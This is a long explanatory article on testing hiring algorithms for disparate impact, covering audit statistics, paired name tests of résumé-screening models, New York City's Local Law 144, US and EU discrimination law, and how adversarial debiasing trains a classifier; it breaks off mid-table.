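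The auditors inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid an adverse impact. This is consistent with the later 2026 study, which examined what pymetrics's models recommended for real applicants rather than how the company built them. A model that passes on the developer's data can still fail in use.

The narrower question seems enough to explain the difference, without blaming the funding. An independent auditor who asked only about the code could have reached the same result. An employer who sees "audited" on a vendor's website needs to know which question the auditor answered.

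### Stages, applicants and dates

The pymetrics study measured recommendations, and the researchers don't know whom the employers eventually hired. They assume that employers usually rejected people whom the software did not recommend, which is plausible given an average of 2,404 applications per position. Some clients also saw results in three colours or five bands instead of a yes or no, so the 0.5 threshold may not match how every employer used the scores.

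Small gaps at each stage can add up. Suppose group B's selection rate is 90% of group A's at the screening, interview and offer stages. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but group B's overall chance of a job offer is only 73% of group A's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A tester who looks only at the final offers can miss a large gap at one stage if a later stage favours the group that was disadvantaged.

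The definition of an applicant determines which tools get tested. New York City requires audits of some hiring software, but only if it assesses people who have applied for a specific position. According to the city's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the requirement does not cover a tool that searches a résumé bank and invites promising people to apply. Such a tool could fail to invite most women, and the later audit would count the uninvited women only if they applied anyway.

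Dates matter because vendors update their models and applicant pools change. If a vendor replaces a classifier in July, a full-year figure mixes two products. A ratio of 0.70 before the change and 0.95 after it could average out to a pass, which would misrepresent the first half of the year and be of little use for predicting the next year. Testing each version separately avoids this but leaves a smaller sample for each test.

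### When race is missing

Race was not recorded for 59.8% of applicants in the pymetrics records, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants had reported. They think their totals are too low, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no answer or test positions with too few answers. But a position's true ratio could be higher or lower than the reported one if the people who declined to answer had done better or worse than those who answered.

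A tester can at least calculate how much the missing answers might matter. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, do this by supposing that everyone with missing information belongs to one group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x people are missing from the data, its selection rate must lie between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

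In the earlier example, a classifier recommends 60% of group A and 45 of 100 people in group B, for a ratio of 0.75. If another 30 applicants gave no answer, group B's rate could be anywhere from 34.6% (45 ÷ 130) to 57.7% (75 ÷ 130), and the ratio anywhere from 0.58 to 0.96. These limits are deliberately extreme, and the employer could narrow them because it knows how many of the 30 its classifier recommended.

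Another approach is to infer race. US lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages, so testers in lending often estimate it from a person's surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on both:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups. One of them lives in an area with 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The products 0.4 × 0.03% and 0.6 × 0.01% are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 67%. The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

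The method is much less accurate for some groups than others. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the estimate depends heavily on neighbourhood and is often wrong for Black people who live in mostly white areas. Marriage and adoption can also give people surnames that suggest the wrong ancestry.

Errors in assigning people to groups can hide a real disparity. Suppose a classifier selects 60% of group A and 45% of group B, but a fifth of the people the tester assigns to each group belong to the other. If the misassigned people are selected at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the tester will measure 57% for group A (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45) and 48% for group B (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60). The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the classifier passes.

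The errors can also exaggerate a disparity. If a lender approves richer applicants more often, and the method misclassifies Black applicants in richer, mostly white areas as white, the people it labels as Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. A tester can't assume that inferred data gives a cautious estimate of the disparity. Using the probabilities as weights, instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group, avoids some of the false certainty but doesn't remove this problem.

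New York City bars auditors from using inferred demographics in the audits it requires. The ban prevents errors from wrong inferences, but it also means auditors can say little about applicants who don't report their race. For a data set like pymetrics's, where well over half the answers are missing, an estimate based on inferred demographics, with a stated margin of error, might be more informative than leaving those applicants out.

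### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the tester prepares two versions of the same application that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, then compares the results. Qualifications can't explain a difference in the results, because they are identical in both versions. The tester doesn't need to know the race of any real applicant.

Researchers first used this method on human recruiters. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the three researchers found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

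Paired tests can detect an effect that a comparison of selection rates would miss. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, and the results are as follows:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 400 |
| Neither version passes | 500 |
| Only the version with a white-sounding name passes | 70 |
| Only the version with a Black-sounding name passes | 30 |

The selection rates are 47% and 43%, a ratio of 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. A z-test that treats the versions as separate applicants shows no significant gap (z is about 1.8). But if the name made no difference, the 100 pairs with different results should split roughly evenly. They split 70 to 30, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. In this example, the name changed the outcome for one pair in ten, including 30 pairs where only the version with the Black-sounding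 name was selected.

Language models that screen résumés are easy to test in this way, because a tester can cheaply run thousands of altered résumés through them. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did so in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%.

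Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the other direction. They asked chat models to decide whom to interview and added realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Results like these apply to a particular model and prompt, so an employer that changes either one needs to run the test again.

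The same idea can help find individual decisions that need review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes giving each person the protected attributes of the favoured group, scoring them again and ranking the decisions by how much the score changes. In a test on US census data, where the "favourable outcome" was an income above $50,000, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people whom the attributes had harmed, while choosing decisions by group membership alone found 6%. The test favours the method, because the paper counts a person as harmed if this same change would reverse the decision. Still, it shows that a reviewer with limited time can find many more of these people this way than by checking members of a group at random.

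Paired tests detect only the influence of whatever the tester changes, which is their main weakness. A model that ignores names may still rely on other proxies. At pymetrics, the classifiers scored gameplay and never received names, so changing the name would have had no effect, yet disparities still appeared. Names can also suggest age or social class, so a tester should use many names for each group. Paired tests measure whether changing a detail affects the decision, while selection rates measure whether outcomes differ between groups, so an auditor who has the access should use both.

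### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make, or substantially help make, hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. An employer that interviews only the top few candidates may have a far larger gap between groups than the one measured in its audit, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

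Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The guidance lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributed to that data or is using the tool for the first time. The companies don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so the law permits the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics.

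Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. About 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex. An earlier review of 13 reports had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

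Missing data made many of the reassuring ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to one group. Under the more realistic assumption that they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, 28% could still be below 0.8.

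The audits also had more basic problems. In 62% of them, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the law requires. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports that seemed to contain results from the same analysis, so a reader could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

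Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a project in which students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. Of the 267 with open jobs under the city's jurisdiction, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Those low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders can't easily check this. Researchers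 call a missing audit "null compliance", because it could mean either a violation or a tool that the law doesn't cover. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

The New York State Comptroller reached a similar conclusion about enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city department in charge had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

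Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but they won't be more informative unless the city also changes what they must measure, starting by requiring separate results for each position.

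### Who picks the sample

Even a careful auditor can reach the wrong answer if the company being audited chooses the data. Suppose a classifier selects 60% of 10,000 people in group A and 45% of 10,000 in group B. The company gives the auditor records for 100 people from each group, including 55 people the classifier selected from A and 47 from B. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.85 in this sample but 0.75 in the full data. The sample could pass for a random one, because random samples of this size often differ from the full data by five percentage points.

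*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) used standard research data sets to show that a company could present a sample that made an unfair model appear to pass the four-fifths rule. Under some conditions, the sample would also pass statistical tests of whether it was representative.

A larger sample makes this harder. With 1,000 people from each group, a selection rate of 55% in group A would be too far from the true 60% to be plausibly due to chance. Making that comparison requires the full records, so Lafargue and colleagues argue that a supervising authority must be able to obtain them on request. Having the auditor draw the sample is safer still, because the company then can't choose which people are in it.

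New York's rules offer little protection here. When employers have too little real data, auditors can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would tend to give every group similar results whatever the real tool did. An employer can also limit the audit to certain dates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law requires the employer to disclose such exclusions, but does not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect. An applicant who reads that an audit left out six months of records cannot find out the ratio for those months.

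## What the law does with a measured disparity

In US employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 can support a disparate impact claim under Title VII, but it does not by itself make a classifier illegal. The plaintiff (the person suing) must first show that a particular practice caused a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity. Congress wrote these stages into the statute in 1991, and they remain law, although federal agencies have mostly stopped bringing such claims since 2025.

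Suppose a rejected Black applicant sues a call-centre company that screens applications with a classifier. The classifier recommended 240 of 400 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, as in the earlier worked example, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Showing what caused the gap

The applicant has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery relied on the difference in racial makeup between the cannery jobs and the other jobs, and the Supreme Court said that this wasn't enough. Likewise, the applicant can't rely on the fact that most of the company's staff are white. If few Black people apply to the call centre because it advertises in the wrong places, the practice to challenge is the advertising rather than the classifier.

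A plaintiff can easily name a classifier as the practice being challenged, but it may combine hundreds of inputs, and an outsider usually can't tell which ones produced the gap. Under Title VII, if the plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The claim is harder to prove if recruiters see the score alongside other information and make their own decisions, because the plaintiff then needs records showing how closely those decisions followed the score.

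The company also can't avoid liability by favouring Black applicants at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The employer then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals, not just the group as a whole. So there are legal as well as statistical reasons to test each stage of hiring separately.

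### Validating the classifier

At the second stage, the employer must demonstrate that the classifier is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff, but Congress moved it to the employer in 1991. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", and courts have disagreed about how strict the standard is. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police, a federal appeals court held that a pass mark with a disparate impact had to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, but other courts have accepted less.

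Employers usually meet this burden through validation, which means gathering evidence that a selection tool measures something the job requires. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 recognise three kinds of validation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that argues the Guidelines are unlawful.

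Evidence of criterion-related validity is data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. The call centre could compare the scores of 200 agents with the share of calls each agent resolved in the first year. Under the Guidelines, the correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) should generally be significant at the 5% level. With 200 agents, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough, although it would explain only 2% of the variation in performance. With 30 agents, the correlation would have to be about 0.36. A small employer may therefore be unable to validate a useful tool, while a large employer can get a significant result for a tool that is nearly useless. This is presumably why the Guidelines call for evidence of a tool's usefulness as well as its validity.

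Another problem is that the company has performance data only for the people it hired, most of whom had high scores. This narrow range tends to lower the correlation between scores and performance. Statisticians can adjust for this, and the Guidelines require employers to report such adjustments. The Guidelines also tell employers to check that the performance measure is fair, because supervisors' ratings can be as biased as any other label.

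Content validity means that the test is a representative sample of the work. A simulated customer call could qualify, but a classifier that scores word choice in résumés would be hard to justify on this basis. Construct validity means that the tool measures a trait that matters for the job, such as patience. The employer has to show both that the tool measures patience and that patient customer service agents do better at the job.

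A developer's accuracy figures don't settle these legal questions. Even if a pymetrics classifier identified an employer's current staff perfectly, the employer would still need evidence that resembling them predicts good work.

Validation takes a lot of work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. The Guidelines require a validity study only when a procedure has an adverse impact, so employers have a strong reason to care about the impact ratio.

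### Is there a better alternative?

If the company validates its classifier, the applicant can propose a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the applicant's expert removes one input, employment gaps, and retrains the model. The new version recommends 58% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Its correlation with performance is 0.29 instead of 0.30. With 200 agents, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

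It is less clear whether a court would call the two versions equally effective. The company might argue that switching costs money, or that 0.29 is lower than 0.30. The applicant must also show that the company refused to adopt the alternative, and it is unsettled whether the company must have turned down an actual offer or whether failing to look for an alternative is enough. Developers can now search thousands of models for an alternative, which makes this stage more important for software than it was for paper tests.

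### The New Haven firefighters

An employer that immediately tries to fix a disparity can face legal risk, as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. All ten candidates eligible for the eight open lieutenant jobs were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

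The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, holding that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates wasn't enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative. One suggestion was to weight the written exam at 30% of the score instead of 60%, but the Court saw no evidence that this would have identified good officers equally well.

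The Court said that Title VII still lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven's mistake was to act after people had studied for the exams, taken them and seen the results.

### Using race or sex in training

A classifier's legal risk depends on how race or sex is used. Measuring selection rates by group changes nobody's result. Setting a lower threshold for Black applicants clearly treats people differently by race, and Title VII also expressly bars employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. Adversarial debiasing falls between these, because the developer uses each person's group during training but the finished model can score applicants without it.

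No Supreme Court decision settles whether changing a model to reduce a measured disparity is disparate treatment. Kroll and colleagues worried in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that *Ricci* could make it legally risky to correct an algorithm after the fact, and preferred to build fairness in from the start. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* was about taking an opportunity away from identifiable people. In Kim's view, an employer that audits a model, finds a bias and changes the model for future applicants takes nothing from anyone, because nobody is entitled to the old model.

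The legal argument against debiasing concerns the developer's purpose. Suppose the call centre retrains its classifier to hide race, and the new version recommends 228 of the 400 white applicants and 51 of the 100 Black applicants. At least 12 white applicants who would have passed now fail. They could argue that they lost out because the company chose the model for its racial results. The Office of Legal Counsel says that race-neutral actions in general "constitute intentional discrimination" against the group that loses when their purpose is to alter racial balance. The Office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from a decision not to hear a school admissions case, so its view is not settled law either.

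Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, defended such methods as a form of affirmative action. This concedes more to the critics than Kim does, and the defence has since weakened. At the end of June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. According to DirectEmployers (2026), employers who follow those guidelines from now on cannot claim that they relied on them in good faith.

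Kim has the better reading of *Ricci*, given what the Court said about designing tests. But the developer's aim probably matters. Collecting more records from a group the model serves badly, or correcting biased labels, makes the model more accurate and is fairly easy to defend. Training until selection rates match, regardless of accuracy, looks much more like the balancing the Justice Department objects to. Whatever the aim, a developer is safer making the change before the model scores any real applicants.

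### How federal agencies withdrew

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

The next change affected lending. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, removing the long-standing "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a lender's neutral policy could be discriminatory because of its results. The bureau argues that the Act's text does not mention effects. The old regulation cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted the *Griggs* approach to apply to credit. Opponents have sued to overturn the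 new rule.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. It did not say that all disparate impact liability was. Instead it reinterpreted each stage of a claim:

| Stage | Usual reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice caused the disparity | The same, with facts showing the causal link from the first court filing |
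| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job-related, often through validation | Tests and similar requirements are presumed job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices fail |
| Alternative | The plaintiff shows that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparity | The same, but the alternative fails if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

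Under the second reading, the call centre would probably win without a validation study, because it would only have to explain why screening résumés plausibly helps it find good agents.

Other agencies followed. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 31 July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, joined the agencies that won't enforce disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

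The EEOC wants to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the federal four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency planned to use two measures and expected one to be final in November 2026 and effective in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rescission did not appear to be final in early December.

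The EEOC is also giving up a source of data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers by job category. In July, the agency proposed ending this requirement, calling the data unnecessary and a burden (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a classifier's selection rates, but they helped the agency look for signs of discrimination.

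### The administration's reasons and the replies

The administration mainly argues that disparate impact law pushes employers to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel says almost any hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will adjust its decisions until the racial numbers look right. The government may not discriminate by race, and under this argument it may not pressure companies to do so either. The FTC gave a similar reason and added that pursuing unintentional discrimination exceeds its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

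This argument has some support at the Supreme Court. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that disparate impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales". In 2015 the Court accepted disparate impact claims in housing, but warned that basing liability on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination, even though Congress wrote that part to cover discriminatory results. The Office of Legal Counsel wants to read Title VII the same way, as a tool for detecting hidden intent.

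Title VII's wording makes that difficult. It requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and it defines "demonstrates" as carrying the burden of persuasion. Presuming that tests are job-related largely reverses that burden. The presumption also covers aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the requirements that the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given Duke Power's segregated workforce. The facts did present that risk, but the Court ruled against the company even though it accepted, for purposes of its decision, that the company had no discriminatory intent.

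Congress told courts to apply the third stage under the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The opinion relies partly on *Wards Cove* for its strict version of that stage, though the passage it quotes first appeared in a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined.

The claim that nearly every practice is at risk also looks too strong if "at risk" means having a gap that is both large and statistically significant. In the pymetrics records, about 89% of the positions tested had no such gap for Black applicants. But pymetrics had trained its models to avoid adverse impact, so other vendors' tools may do worse. *Ricci* also suggests that an employer with a job-related test has a good defence, although New Haven's panic shows that employers don't always trust that defence.

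Some critics come from within the EEOC. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes Commissioner Kotagal's objection about AI tools. The firm also points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute.

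### What employers still face

An employer that stops testing can still lose a lawsuit. A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing. Courts must apply the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents regardless of agency policy.

The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Workday denies discriminating. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A vendor could therefore be liable along with its customers. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The Justice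 Department's opinion does not cover that claim, because age discrimination falls under a different statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel says does not raise the same problems.

State laws still apply. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case over automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A group of states issued joint guidance in September 2026.

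Employers now face legal risk both for adjusting results by race and for ignoring a disparity. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, welcomed the Justice Department's opinion and predicted that the EEOC would sue companies that had made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. The agency's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. But an employer that ignores a large gap still risks a private suit. Measuring the gap remains much safer than adjusting results by race. If there is a gap, the employer can check whether the tool predicts job performance and replace it if it doesn't, which is defensible under either view of the law.

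### The European approach

European Union law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular sex or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it objectively. The law has no four-fifths rule, and a claimant does not always need statistics. To justify a neutral rule, the employer needs a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. A rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. The call centre would find this test much harder to satisfy than the Justice Department's version of business necessity.

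The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for bias. It also permits them, more clearly than US law does, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

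## How adversarial debiasing trains a classifier

A developer who finds an unjustified gap can retrain the classifier with adversarial debiasing. This method uses two models, a predictor that scores people for the task and an adversary that guesses each person's group from those scores. The training algorithm adjusts the adversary to improve its guesses, and adjusts the predictor both to fit the labels and to make those guesses worse. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor.

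### Where the method came from

Adversarial training became famous in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Adversarial debiasing grew out of a related technique for adapting a model to a kind of data that has no labels. For example, a company might have film reviews labelled positive or negative and want a model that also works on unlabelled book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues trained a network to rely only on what the two kinds of review have in common.

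A neural network processes its inputs in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable weights, and passes the results to the next. The layers between the inputs and the output are called hidden layers. Ganin and colleagues used an adversary to predict, from the output of a hidden layer, where each example came from. They trained the rest of the network to make this prediction as hard as possible.

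Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness by having the adversary predict a protected attribute. Their network turned each person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation. From this list, one part of the network predicted the label, another reconstructed the original record, and the adversary predicted the person's sex or race. On census and hospital data, this gave a better balance of accuracy and equal selection rates than an earlier method across most of the range they tested. They also saw a practical advantage, since one team could remove the group information from the data and another could then build any classifier on the result.

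Many companies know the sex or race of only some of their users. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore tested how many users with known sex or race the adversary needs. In most cases 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to significantly affect the gaps between men and women. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps more, and more consistently, than one trained on a typical sample, but it also lowered accuracy more.

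Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell introduced the best-known version in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). Their adversary takes the predictor's final output as input instead of a hidden layer.

### Gradient reversal

Training algorithms work by reducing a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

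L = −[ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ]

Here y is the true label (0 or 1) and ŷ is the predicted probability that y is 1. If the true label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss.

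This causes a problem when an adversary reads a hidden layer. Ordinary training would lower the adversary's loss along with the predictor's, so the hidden layers would come to carry more information about the group. Ganin and colleagues avoid this with a gradient reversal layer, a device from the earlier paper *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It sits between the hidden layers and the adversary. Numbers pass forward through it unchanged, but it flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The adversary's own weights therefore change to improve its guesses, while the hidden layers' weights change to make those guesses worse:

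θ ← θ − μ(∇L_P − λ∇L_A)

In this formula, θ stands for the hidden layers' weights, μ for the step size, L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's loss. The developer chooses λ, and a higher value removes more group information but usually reduces accuracy more.

### Reading a hidden layer or the output

An adversary that reads a hidden layer imposes a stricter requirement than one that reads the output, because a hidden layer usually contains many numbers and the output may be only one. If those numbers contain no information about the group, neither does any score calculated from them. Edwards and Storkey limit the gap in selection rates according to how well the best available rule can guess the group. Suppose that rule guesses "group 1" for 60% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. If the classifier belongs to the family of rules searched to find the best one, its selection rates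 can't differ by more than 15 percentage points. Beutel and colleagues warn that the stricter requirement on the hidden layer may harm accuracy.

An adversary that reads the output checks only the score, which is what affects people. It also works with models that have no hidden layers. But the hidden layers of a larger model may still contain group information, which matters if the developer reuses them for another task.

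The adversary takes the classifier's score as input, not its yes-or-no decision. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every decision the same, so the decisions would provide no gradient for training.

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, tried both versions to predict who would reoffend, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The hidden-layer version was less stable and needed more tuning, so they mostly used the output version, which cut the gap between the shares of Black and white people rated high-risk from 21 percentage points to 2. A standard measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

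Researchers haven't settled on one version. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing treatments for individuals, has its adversary read a hidden layer.

### One training step

In Zhang and colleagues' method, each step starts with a batch of training records. The predictor scores them, the adversary guesses each record's group from its score, and the algorithm calculates both losses. It then changes the adversary's weights in the usual way to lower the adversary's loss.

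The predictor's update is more complicated. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The algorithm moves those weights a small step in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h(g) − αh

- The first term, g, makes the predictions more accurate.
- The second, proj_h(g), is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it stops the search for accuracy from making the group easier to guess.
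- The third, αh, makes the group harder to guess. The developer sets its strength, α.

Suppose a lender's predictor has two weights, a district weight for living in the north of the town and an income weight. As in the earlier example, most people in the north belong to group 1. At some point in training, the gradient g is (−4, −3), so raising either weight would improve the predictions. The gradient h is (−2, 0), so raising the district weight would make the group easier to guess, while changing the income weight would make no difference.

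The projection is (g·h ÷ h·h) × h, or (8 ÷ 4) × (−2, 0), which is (−4, 0). With α at 1, the full expression is (−4, −3) − (−4, 0) − (−2, 0), or (2, −3). With a step size of 0.1, the district weight falls by 0.2 and the income weight rises by 0.3. Leaving out terms gives different results:

| Terms used | Change in district weight | Change in income weight |
|---|---|---|
| g alone (ordinary training) | +0.4 | +0.3 |
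| g − αh (no projection) | +0.2 | +0.3 |
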